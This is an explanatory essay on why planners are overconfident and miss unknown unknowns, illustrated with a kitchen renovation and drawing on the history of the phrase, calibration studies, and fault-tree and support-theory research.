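# Why people miss the flaws in their own plans, and what they do not know they do not know

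## What counts as a flaw in a plan, and what an unknown unknown is

People are usually surer of their own plans than they should be, and they overlook faults that others notice quickly. Psychologists have studied overconfidence since the 1960s, and researchers have blamed it for bad decisions about war, medical treatment, company takeovers and new businesses. Engineers and military buyers saw projects finish late for reasons no one had written down at the start, and they called these reasons "unknown unknowns". The term is now in general use and covers several kinds of ignorance.

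A family wants to renovate its kitchen. It plans to knock through the wall to the dining room, replace the old floor tiles, fit cabinets and a large fridge, and finish in six weeks for $30,000. The plan has four things wrong with it. The family believes the wall carries no weight, but the bedroom floor rests on it, so removing it will require a steel beam and an engineer's fee. The family knows it hasn't heard whether the tiler is free in May, and has written "tiler??" in the margin of the plan. Nobody has measured the front door, which is two inches narrower than the fridge. The old floor tiles contain asbestos, so chiseling them out would be dangerous, and nobody in the family has ever heard that floor tiles can contain it.

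A flaw in a plan is a false assumption, a missing step or an unconsidered event that would make the plan fail or cost more than expected. The family's assumption about the wall is false, and measuring the door and testing the tiles are missing steps. The tiler is a less obvious case. If the family has a second tiler in mind, the question marks do no harm. If the six weeks depend on the tiler saying yes, the plan has a flaw, which the family has noted in the margin but not dealt with. A plan can also go badly without having a flaw in this sense. For example, a family might know that its cabinet maker is close to bankruptcy, accept the risk to get a discount, and lose its deposit.

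The tiler's diary is a known unknown, something relevant that the planner knows they don't know. The door and the asbestos are unknown unknowns, relevant things that the family does not know about and is not aware of not knowing. In *Known Unknowns*, a *Management Science* paper on confidence, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) split unknown unknowns into two types. A person would recognise a retrievable unknown as missing if prompted, but would first have to be taught that an unretrievable unknown is relevant.

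Their example is an intelligence analyst estimating the chance that Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she asks herself whether Iraq has enriched uranium and realises that she does not know, the uranium is a known unknown. If she knows that a bomb needs enriched uranium but does not think of it while making her estimate, it is a retrievable unknown, since a question would remind her of it. For a novice who has never learned that bombs need enriched uranium, it is unretrievable, because asking what is missing will not bring it to mind. In the kitchen example, the door is retrievable, because asking whether the fridge will fit through it would prompt someone to measure it. The asbestos is unretrievable, because the family could study its two sheets of paper all weekend without thinking of it.

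These definitions need some care when applied to a family's plan rather than an analyst's estimate. Walters and colleagues wrote about evidence, meaning facts that would change a person's confidence if the person knew them. A plan can also lack an action, such as sending a piece of tile to a laboratory. This difference matters little in practice, because each missing action goes with a fact that would have prompted it.

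False beliefs are harder to classify. Strictly, the wall is an unknown unknown too, since the family does not know that it holds up the bedroom and is unaware of not knowing. It is still worth distinguishing false beliefs from unknown unknowns, because the wall is in the plan. Anyone who reads the two sheets can point to "knock through wall" and ask how the family knows that this is safe, whereas no line mentions the front door.

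The definition of a retrievable unknown does not specify how strong a prompt may be. "What else might you be missing?" may or may not bring the door to mind. "Have you measured the front door?" certainly will, but whoever asks that has already found the gap. Walters and colleagues make a related point about persuading other people, which is that the persuader cannot necessarily retrieve what somebody else could. A friend who has never bought a large fridge is no better placed than the family to ask about the door.

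Known unknowns also vary in how specific they are. "We don't know if the tiler is free in May" is specific, so the family knows whom to call. "We know nothing about plumbing" is general. Walters and colleagues say they are unsure which kind does more to make a person's confidence match their accuracy.

### Unknown to whom

Each of these labels describes a relation between a fact and a particular person. The neighbours, whose house has the same floor plan, took out the same wall three years ago and remember what the beam cost, so the family could find out by asking them. The asbestos is an unretrievable unknown for the family, but in a kitchen that old, a surveyor would check the floor for it first, as a matter of routine.

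Other things are unknown to everybody. Suppose a joist under the sink has been rotting unseen for ten years. Nobody knows about that joist, but any builder knows that joists under sinks rot, and can set aside money for trouble under the floor without knowing what the trouble will be. Now suppose the sealant on the new worktop gives off something harmful that no laboratory has thought to measure. Nobody knows about the harm, or even that sealant can cause that kind of harm, so hiring an expert would not help.

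So "nobody could have known" is true of the sealant but false of the tiles. The family can't tell the two cases apart on their own, because they have heard of neither. A planner who discovers an unknown unknown after the event learns only that they didn't know about it themselves. Someone has to check whether neighbours or people in the trade knew.

An unknown unknown can be good news. The tiles may cover sound oak boards, which would save the family the price of a new floor. An unknown unknown is a flaw only if it makes the plan fail or cost more than expected.

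### Where the phrase came from

The best-known early diagram of what people do not know about themselves is the Johari window, named after the first names of the American psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham. Ingham and Luft (1955) called it a graphic model of interpersonal awareness in *The Johari Window*, published in the proceedings of a training laboratory in group development at UCLA. The model is a square divided into four quadrants. *The New Johari Window*, a later revision, describes the original's "blind" quadrant as holding behaviour, feelings and motivation that others know about and the person does not. The "hidden" quadrant holds what the person knows and others do not, the "unknown" quadrant holds what neither knows, and the public quadrant holds what both know.

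The Johari window concerns people's characters. Applied to a person's house, it would clearly put the load-bearing wall in the blind quadrant, because the neighbours know about it and the owner doesn't. It has no place for the tiler, because Luft and Ingham sorted things by who knows them, not by whether people are aware of their own ignorance. That awareness is the whole difference between a known unknown and an unknown unknown.

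The phrase "unknown unknowns" may have been in print by 1950. A post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, archived by LINGUIST List as *unknown unknowns*, quotes a sentence about a field so full of unknowns that they tend to remain "unknown unknowns". The sentence apparently comes from the *Social Work Journal* of that year, though the poster could not confirm it. The phrase became common in the 1960s among people who built aircraft and missiles for the American government.

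They needed it for a practical reason. In the early 1960s the Defense Department pushed its suppliers towards fixed-price contracts, so a company had to name a price for a machine that nobody had built yet. The OSD Historical Office's official history of weapons buying in that decade describes one large contractor whose share of business on a cost-reimbursement basis fell from 75 to 25 percent between 1962 and 1965. Its volume of work stayed about the same, but the number of contract changes quadrupled because the company now billed for surprises through amendments.

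In 1968 the industry's trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, sponsored a study of why this kept happening. Hudson Drake of the manufacturer North American Rockwell took part, and argued that a contractor faces two kinds of technical unknown: those it knows about and believes it can solve, whose cost it can estimate quite precisely, and "unanticipated unknowns", whose cost it cannot estimate at all. The history's example is the brakes of the C-5A, a very large military transport aircraft. Standard brakes of carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate, so the builders had to develop beryllium ones. Every project the association reviewed had needed substantial technical revisions during engineering development, and Drake doubted that any procedure could prevent such revisions on a project of more than trivial size.

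It is an argument meant to persuade a customer. Contractors who wanted to escape fixed prices had good reason to describe their overruns as unforeseeable, and according to the same official history, competition for money regularly produced cost estimates that were too optimistic. The brakes are not an especially clear example either, because someone had assumed that the standard kind would do, which looks more like the family's wall than like its asbestos.

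By 1969 the record of a Senate hearing on the defence budget included a passage, which the LINGUIST List post also quotes, about how hard it was to fix production costs in advance when engineering development came with "all of its 'unknowns' and 'unknown unknowns'". Engineers had already shortened the term to "unk-unk". In March 1970 *Time* magazine reported that aerospace men had "come down with a severe case" of unk-unks, a line quoted in the dictionary entry *unk-unk* on the website of A Way with Words, an American radio programme about language. Gilbert Fitzhugh, who had chaired a presidential panel on the Defense Department, used the term before the Senate Armed Services Committee in December 1971. Acquisition Talk's *You can't place a price on an unknown* (2021) reprints his testimony, in which he said that research engineers can plan for some unknowns from experience, "but there always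 seem to be surprises". He thought it should be axiomatic that nobody can put a price on an unknown.

A second entry at A Way with Words defines an unk-unk as trouble that nobody foresaw and nobody could have foreseen. This is much stricter than the definition Walters and colleagues use. The asbestos would not qualify under the stricter one, because a surveyor would have anticipated it. The stricter definition also suits anyone who has to explain an overrun, because calling the cause an unk-unk then implies that nobody could have foreseen it. The looser definition depends only on what the planner knew and was aware of not knowing, so it leaves open whether somebody else could have helped.

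The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous on 12 February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, used it at a Pentagon briefing. According to CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a rush transcript that differs slightly from the official wording, a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Reports had found no evidence of a direct link. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns and known unknowns, "but there're also unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know". He added that in the history of free countries the last category tends to be the difficult one. He did not invent the distinction. In his 2011 memoir he wrote that he had first heard a variant of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, which traces it back to aerospace.

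Rumsfeld's classification holds up well, but it was a poor answer to the question, and the reporters noticed at once. One asked whether this was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld would not say. Another pointed out that the question asked only whether Rumsfeld knew of evidence, which was not unknowable. By the definitions above, a link between Iraq and terrorists was a known unknown, because everybody in the room was aware of not knowing about it.

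Rumsfeld made a better case that June, in remarks published by NATO (2002). He compared the dates of significant events with the dates on which intelligence services learned of them. Countries that spent heavily on intelligence had learned of some events two, four or six years late, and in some cases as many as thirteen. Such a list can only be drawn up afterwards, which makes unknown unknowns hard to work with.

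The three labels leave out a fourth possibility, which the philosopher Ann Kerwin had already covered in 1993. Smithson's *How can we know unknown unknowns?* describes a two-by-two table that others have made from her paper, in which the fourth box is "unknown knowns". The term has never had a settled meaning. In Errol Morris's 2013 documentary about him, Rumsfeld first explained unknown knowns as things you think you know but turn out not to, which would fit the family's wall. Later in the film he changed this to things you know without knowing that you know them. Since the term can mean either, "false belief" is the safer name for the wall.

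### Too sure, or missing something

Walters and colleagues also use Iraq to introduce a distinction that matters for every kind of plan. In 2001 a group of influential members of Congress wrote to President George W. Bush that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had restarted his weapons programmes. The programmes did not exist. Most earlier research would attribute such certainty to people seeking out and overweighting evidence that favours what they already believe. Walters and colleagues accept that this happens, and add that people also fail to consider evidence they don't have.

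Their example of missing evidence is Hussein's reason for obstructing the weapons inspectors. He might have wanted the world to think he had the weapons, to look strong, or to think he did not, to avoid an invasion. Noticing that nobody knew his reason would have added no fact about the weapons, but it should have made people less certain. Later reporting suggested that he feared a coup or a rebellion at home more than an American attack, and so preferred to leave everyone unsure whether he had the weapons. The example illustrates how neglecting missing evidence may have contributed to the certainty, but it cannot show how much each source contributed.

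Why people are too sure and why certain things never come to mind are two questions that are easy to confuse. They are connected, since a person who thinks of fewer gaps will tend to feel surer. In experiments, Walters and colleagues lowered misplaced confidence by having people list what they did not know. They predict that appreciating unknowns pulls confidence towards 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of possible answers, which is where somebody with no information would start. For "will the kitchen be finished by the end of June, yes or no?" it is one half.

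A family that lowers its confidence in its renovation plan from near certainty to one half may now be very well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But there is still asbestos in its floor, and someone is about to chisel into it. A complete list of possible problems doesn't guarantee a sensible forecast either. A family that has thought of the beam, the tiler, the door and the tiles can still believe the builder's optimistic forecast over the neighbours' pessimistic one because it badly wants the kitchen by summer.

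Planners can also forecast in two ways. The inside view uses the details of the plan itself, so the family adds up the days for demolition, wiring, tiling and cabinets and arrives at six weeks. The outside view uses the results of similar past projects, so the family asks ten households on the street how long their kitchens took, and gets a figure that includes time lost to surprises none of those households could have named beforehand.

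## How overconfidence is measured and how large it is

To measure overconfidence, researchers need many judgements, each with a stated confidence and an answer they can check. Suppose the family says it is 90 percent sure that the kitchen will be finished in six weeks, and the work takes eleven. The family may not have been overconfident, because even a careful person's 90 percent predictions are wrong one time in ten.

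The standard method uses questions with two possible answers. The person picks an answer and says how likely it is to be right, from 50 percent (a pure guess) to 100 percent. Researchers check the person's calibration by comparing these figures with how often the answers are right. The overconfidence score is the person's average confidence minus their share of correct answers.

Suppose a builder forecasts whether each of twenty jobs will finish on time. She is 90 percent sure of ten forecasts and gets seven right. She is 60 percent sure of the other ten and gets six right. Her average confidence is 75 percent and she is right 65 percent of the time, so her overconfidence score is plus 10 points. This score doesn't show that she is perfectly calibrated at 60 percent and 20 points too sure at 90 percent, so researchers also draw a calibration curve, which plots the share of correct answers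 at each level of confidence.

### Nearly certain and often wrong

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a classic experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. Their accuracy matched their odds reasonably well up to 3 to 1, but hardly rose between 3 to 1 and 100 to 1. Answers given at 100 to 1 should be right about 99 percent of the time, but these were right 73 percent of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, people were right 90 percent of the time, which would have justified odds of 9 to 1. More than half of their judgements were at odds above 50 to 1.

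In case the first group hadn't understood odds, the researchers gave a second group a 20-minute lecture on probability, a chart for converting odds into percentages, and a warning about calibration. This helped somewhat, but the second group still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of the questions, and got 83 percent of those right when they should have got 98 percent. The researchers also offered people a bet that would lose money for anyone whose odds were too high. Most were eager to play, and they lost a good deal, which the researchers gave back afterwards.

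Suicides are more common than homicides, but 30 percent of the first group gave odds above 50 to 1 that the reverse was true. Slovic and colleagues suggest that murders come to mind more easily, and that people did not notice they were treating ease of recall as evidence. The family could be certain about its wall for a similar reason. People who have seen many walls come down on television may not notice that they have no other evidence.

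Another way to measure overconfidence is to ask people for a range. For example, they might give a low and a high figure that they are 98 percent sure the length of the Nile lies between. If their confidence were justified, 2 percent of the true values would fall outside their ranges. Slovic and colleagues report that in experiments with many kinds of people and questions, 20 to 50 percent did.

Experts can do just as badly. In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialise in how soil and rock behave under load, to predict how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged seven separate embankments, and each range really had a 50% chance of containing the true height,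 the chance of all seven missing would be 1 in 128. But they all judged the same embankment, so if its clay was unusual, they would all have missed for the same reason. The result is therefore only modest evidence about how wrong experts usually are.

### Three things called overconfidence

Being too sure of the length of the Nile doesn't seem to have much to do with thinking that you drive better than your neighbour. Researchers had called both of these overconfidence and often assumed that they had the same cause. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three meanings:

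- Overestimation is thinking that you are better than you are. A student who believes she got five quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated her score.
- Overplacement is thinking that you are better than other people when you aren't. A student who believes she came top, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
- Overprecision is being more certain than the evidence allows. The too-narrow ranges for the Nile are overprecise.

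Two-choice questions cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. If someone is 95 percent sure that absinthe is a precious stone, being too sure that they answered correctly is the same mistake as being too sure of the belief. About three quarters of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy found used this method.

Overestimation and overplacement tend to change in opposite directions as tasks get harder. People overestimate how well they did on hard trivia quizzes, but most rate themselves below the median at hard things such as juggling or riding a unicycle. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate how well they did, yet most consider themselves better than average at driving, which is easy with practice.

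Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about how they themselves have done, and less about how others have. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz and expects everyone else to score 5 too. The quiz turns out to be very hard. She gets 1 right and has a rough feeling that it went about that badly. A sensible estimate mixes what she expected with how it felt:

estimate = *w* × expected score + (1 − *w*) × felt score

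The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and it should be larger when the feeling is less reliable. If *w* is 0.2, she estimates her score at 1.8. Her feeling is a worse guide to other people's scores, because she may just be bad at the subject, so *w* should be larger for them. If it is 0.5, she estimates that they scored 3. If everybody scored 1, she has overestimated her own score by 0.8 but still wrongly believes she did worse than the others. On an easy quiz where everybody scores 9, the same weights give estimates of 8.2 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her own score and wrongly thinks she beat them.

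Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took eighteen ten-question quizzes: six easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, they estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Average, in points out of 10 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Own estimate of it | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
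| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

The overplacement figures account for any real difference between the participant and the other person. Before the quizzes, the students expected to do exactly as well as others, so the pattern doesn't come from vanity. The pattern persisted through eighteen rounds of feedback. In planning, a family facing a difficult renovation may well expect too much of itself and set a bad schedule, even while believing that the neighbours would handle the work better.

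Overprecision, by contrast, appeared on easy, medium and hard quizzes, in students' estimates of both their own scores and others'. The students had also assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, and for each student Moore and Healy picked out the range of scores whose probabilities added up to as near 90 percent as possible. These ranges carried 90.5 percent confidence on average but contained the true score 73.1 percent of the time. Moore and Healy say their theory does little to explain this overprecision.

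### Chess players, and whether it is always the same people

Trivia quizzes are unusual in that people seldom find out how good they are at trivia. Tournament chess players, by contrast, each have an Elo rating, a public number calculated from their results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025), Heck, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years.

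On average, the players put their true ability 89 points above their rating. By the standard Elo formula, a player with an 89-point advantage takes about 63 percent of the points, so these players in effect expected to score that well against opponents with the same rating. Because ratings can lag behind players who are improving, the researchers checked them again a year later. Only 11.3 percent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. The top-rated players were calibrated and the lowest-rated overestimated themselves most, which resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect.

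An earlier study by Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), which *Unskilled and optimistic* summarises, found much the same when chess and poker players predicted their scores before a tournament. By contrast, professional bookmakers, expert bridge players and weather forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or no overconfidence, according to Plous (1993) in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and over many such forecasts can check whether it rains 70 percent of the time. Chess ratings give players feedback on how well they play, but not on how accurately they judge their own play.

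It is hard to tell whether some people are overconfident about everything, because overconfidence is scored as confidence minus accuracy, so a person who does badly on two tests will tend to look overconfident on both. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people to identify objects in very fuzzy images, a task on which people's estimates of their scores had no relation to their actual scores. Li, Hale and Moore (2024), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, used forecasts of baseball games, reasoning puzzles and guesses of people's weight, and repeated the study with the same participants ten months later. They found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable from one task to another, but overprecision may have been, depending on how they measured it.

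Two research teams on opposite sides of this dispute then ran a study together, agreeing on the tests and registering their predictions before they collected any data. In *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, 942 American adults did new tasks on which performance was ostensibly random, so nobody had good reason to expect to do well. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others too, and the teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". The result concerns differences between people and leaves open how far the average person's confidence is from the truth. It is still useful when choosing someone to write a schedule, because a person who was sure of the last one for no good reason may be sure of this one too.

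### Is it an artefact?

*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, opens by asking which city in each pair has more people within its limits: Denver or Phoenix, San Jose or Seattle, Indianapolis or Columbus. The answers are Phoenix, San Jose and Columbus. On questions like these, his 200 test-takers were 75 percent confident on average but right only 45 percent of the time, worse than if they had tossed a coin. It is reasonable to guess that the city you hear more about is bigger, because it usually is, but these pairs are exceptions.

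Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) raised essentially this objection to the whole literature in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, and Peter Juslin and others developed it. People who can't recall an answer fall back on a clue, and their confidence reflects how often that clue works in the world they know. If a researcher picks questions because they are interesting, the clue will fail on many of them, and sensible people will look overconfident. The remedy is to draw questions at random from a subject people are familiar with.

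Gigerenzer and colleagues also predicted, and confirmed in two experiments, that people's confidence in single answers differs systematically from their estimate of how many they got right overall. Gigerenzer argued that probability theory treats these as separate questions, so it isn't an error to answer them differently. This is hard to accept as a complete defence because, as Dorst points out, anyone who is 80 percent confident in each of a set of answers must, to be coherent, expect 80 percent of them to be right. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the research programme that Gigerenzer was attacking, replied that people's probability judgements of any kind ought to be calibrated. Moore and Healy offer a more practical explanation, that confidence in single answers mixes overprecision with overestimation, while a guess at the total score needn't mix the two.

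Drawing questions at random shrinks overconfidence but does not reliably remove it. Moore and Healy think it shrinks partly because a random set contains plenty of easy questions, on which people tend to be underconfident. Dorst drew his pairs at random from the twenty most populous American cities, the kind of test Gigerenzer recommended, and found average confidence of 79.8 percent against 68.0 percent correct. The three pairs above came from the harder part of that random set. People are also overconfident about things other than trivia. Plous describes experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people made more than 10,000 predictions about what they and others would do, and were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent.

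A different objection is that careless use of the confidence scale can look like overconfidence. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure of each of a hundred answers and gets ninety right, but marks the scale carelessly, putting half of them down as 100 percent and half as 80 percent. She will be right about 90 percent of the time in both groups. Her careless marking alone will make her look overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

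This kind of error can mislead researchers. Some had found that very overconfident children did better than others as a memory task went on, which suggested that overconfidence helps children learn. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* (2026) repeated the work and simulated it, and found that the advantage came from how the groups had been chosen and from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A child who happens to do badly in the first round looks overconfident, and will probably do better in the next whatever she believes.

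Random error can bend a calibration curve, but it can't easily produce an average gap of 12 points. The sloppy woman's errors go both ways, so her average confidence is still 90 percent and her overall score is zero. Random error also fits the chess players poorly, because regression would make strong players underrate themselves about as much as weak players overrate themselves, and the strongest players were calibrated. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, designed three experiments to separate real bias from the statistical effects that are inevitable when judgements are imperfect. They still found overconfidence, but only a little on two-choice questions and a great deal when people gave ranges.

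Dorst makes the most radical objection, that perfectly rational people can be miscalibrated and that researchers should expect them to be. He imagines Bianca, who can read the exact bias of any coin from its markings. She looks at a series of coins with different biases and states her confidence that each will land heads. Over many series she is perfectly calibrated. But in the series where 60 percent of the coins landed heads, her average confidence is 72.7 percent, so she looks almost 13 points overconfident. Some of those series had coins that were less likely to land heads, which she could see and allow for, but others had bad luck with the flips, which she couldn't foresee. Sorting quiz questions into hard and easy after seeing the answers makes ordinary people look overconfident on the hard ones in the same way, so that overconfidence is not in itself a sign of irrationality.

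Dorst then compared this ideal with his city data. Real people did much worse than Bianca, though by less than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest. A model of people who are rational on average but make large random errors fitted better, but it almost never produced scores as low as the real ones. Only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5 percent correct or less, whereas real people got 45.2 percent of his hard questions right. So he tried another model, in which a person's evidence about a whole subject can be misleading, as when a pupil's geography textbook is out of date. This model fitted well, but Dorst says that he only thought of applying it after seeing the results and that readers should treat it with caution.

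Dorst's argument is a good reason not to call people irrational because of a calibration score. It matters less to someone planning a kitchen, because a family whose textbook is out of date still has to pay for the beam. Dorst also calls calibration scores a great guide to how wrong someone's past judgements were and how to do better.

Dorst is less persuasive on overprecision. He treats a 90 percent range as two claims, that the true value is above the bottom figure and that it is below the top one, each held with 95 percent confidence. On a hard test, he calculates, perhaps only three quarters of such claims will be true even for rational people, so half of the true values will fall outside the range, a quarter on each side. But Moore and Healy's students were overprecise on the easy quizzes too. Dorst also suggests that people may offer a narrow range because a specific guess is more useful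 than a safe one. He accepted in an online discussion that, if so, paying people for honest ranges should make a difference.

Moore and Healy paid students up to two dollars for each set of probabilities, under a rule that lowered their expected earnings if they exaggerated. Someone who thinks a score of 6 has a 70 percent chance and a score of 7 has a 30 percent chance would earn $1.58 on average by saying so, and $1.40 by claiming to be certain of 6. The students were still overprecise, so overprecision has held up best of the three forms of overconfidence. Overestimation and overplacement both reverse depending on how hard the task is, although the chess players are strong evidence of overestimation among people who had ample opportunity to learn how good they were.

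The size of overprecision depends heavily on how much people know. After the students had taken a quiz, their 90 percent ranges contained their own score or the other person's 85.6 percent of the time, close to the intended 90 percent. Before they had seen the questions, their ranges did so only 55.1 percent of the time. A family scheduling a renovation before anyone has lifted a floor tile is in a position like that of the students who had not yet seen the questions.

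## Why people do not notice what a plan leaves out

The family's two sheets of paper don't mention the front door, so a reader will notice the omission only if they think of the door themselves. Psychologists have measured how well people do this by deleting part of a list of possible problems and checking whether readers allow for what is missing.

### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers draw fault trees for systems such as nuclear waste stores. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, reprinting a 1978 paper) used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches and a catch-all labelled "All Other Problems". Slovic and colleagues reproduce the instructions, which asked people to picture 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and to say how many of those delays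 each branch caused. The instructions added that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

One group of college students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees with three branches deleted and were not told that anything was missing. Their average answers, in percent, were as follows.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief deleted (29) | Battery, fuel and engine deleted (26) |
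|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Starter motors break just as often when the diagram leaves them out, so the catch-all in the middle column should have taken over the shares of the three deleted branches. That would have raised it sixfold, from 7.8 to 46.8 (7.8 + 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1), but it didn't quite double.

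Most of the missing share went to the three remaining branches, in proportion to their original sizes. Students split the delays due to battery, fuel and engine roughly 50:36:14 with the full tree, and the split with the shortened tree was the same to within a point. They treated the three branches as nearly all the causes and scaled them up to fit.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged cars less likely overall to fail to start. This result is more worrying for a planner, because a family that lists few possible problems may conclude that few exist.

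The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree gave 6.0 percent to "all other problems". The 16 who saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief gave it 21.5 percent, but they should have given it 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to what was missing as lay people, which is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the deleted share into "all other problems" and the students moved only 16 percent. The groups were very small, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still failed to allow fully for what was missing.

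These results do not show how often batteries are actually to blame. The "should have been" figures show only whether the groups agree with each other, and the students who saw the full tree may have overrated its branches simply because those branches were listed.

### Support theory

In standard probability theory, an event has one probability however anyone describes it. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler dropped this assumption in *Support Theory* (1994), where people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description, or hypothesis, has some amount of support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. That evidence may be hard data or just an impression, such as how well a student called Jim fits the stereotype of an engineer. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability that it is A is

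P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's second part is a rule about detail. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate it with "homicide", which covers the same deaths as "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". The longer description generally has at least as much support as the short one, and judging its two parts separately yields at least as much again:

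s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger)

Spelling out the parts of a category is called unpacking. Koehler and colleagues write that it may raise support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked, or by making possibilities they already had in mind more prominent.

The car data show how large the effect can be. Let B be "battery, fuel or engine" and A be "anything else", and use the students' full-tree answers as the support values. B's support is 26.4 + 19.3 + 7.6 = 53.3. A's support, with its parts spelled out, is 46.8, so P(A,B) is 46.8 / (46.8 + 53.3), or about 47 percent. The shortened tree still lists the parts of B, so B's support should stay at 53.3, but it reduces A to one line. Students gave that line 14 percent, which by the formula means that s(A) was about 8.7, less than a fifth of the support the same causes had when they were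 listed separately.

The same calculation gives the same fraction, 0.19, for the other shortened tree and 0.35 for the mechanics. These are rough figures from published averages, and with fewer than thirty students in each group, the match between the two trees could be due to chance.

Support theory also predicts that when people judge several possibilities one at a time, each against "not this one", their answers will add up to more than 100 percent. "Not this one" is always a packed category, so people give each possibility too high a probability. Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff at Stanford University that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken. People then judged the chance of each major, with questions about other students mixed in. Only 7 of the 115 gave probabilities that added up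 to 100 percent or less. Other researchers have found the same excess among physicians and options traders. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, point out that the excess typically disappears when people compare one specific possibility with another, so it doesn't come from favouring whatever the question happens to mention.

How much the catch-all loses depends on what it is up against. Koehler and colleagues propose that its support is multiplied by a factor *w*, where

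w = 1 − b × s(A)

Here A is the possibility being considered and *b* is a positive number. As the case for A gets stronger, *w* gets smaller and the alternatives shrink more.

Invented numbers show how this could affect the family. Suppose "finished on time" has a support of 4, and four different causes of delay have a support of 1 each. The fair estimate of the chance of finishing on time is 4 / (4 + 4), or 50 percent. If *b* is 0.1, then *w* is 0.6, and the family's estimate is 4 / (4 + 2.4), or 62.5 percent. Now suppose the family spends a weekend reading about kitchens and finds twice as much support for finishing on time and for each cause of delay. The fair estimate is still 50 percent, but *w* falls to 0.2 and the family's estimate rises to 8 / (8 + 1.6), or 83 percent, even though the new evidence favours neither outcome.

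Experiments show this effect in other kinds of judgment. In one that Brenner and Koehler describe, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. After they got further information that made all five look more suspicious, their five probabilities added up to even more than before. Brenner and Koehler explain the pattern with the example of an election. People asked whether a popular incumbent will win tend to weigh reasons he might win against reasons he might lose, without considering how each challenger could beat him. A family with a convincing schedule could do the same, weighing the schedule against a vague idea of delay.

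### Why the catch-all gets too little

Support theory describes how much weight a packed category loses but does not establish why. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations of the car result in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

One explanation is availability. People judge by what comes to mind, and "all other problems" does not bring a broken starter motor to mind. Another is ambiguity. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter could go under either branch, so someone whose tree has no starting branch can sensibly file it under the battery. To that extent people are not misled by the shortened tree, and 46.8 percent is too high a target for "all other problems". The last explanation is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes, and so infer that any missing causes are rare.

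Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the fault tree was. They also had people produce causes and sort causes as separate tasks, to distinguish failures of memory from disagreements about which category a cause belonged in. They found that the broad problem was availability, or how easily causes come to mind, and that ambiguity added to it wherever the tree's designers could not remove it. People had clear expectations of what a trustworthy fault tree looks like, but credibility accounted for none of the shortfall. This may not apply to a list from a real expert, because a family that gets a checklist from a surveyor has good reason to think the surveyor left off only minor things.

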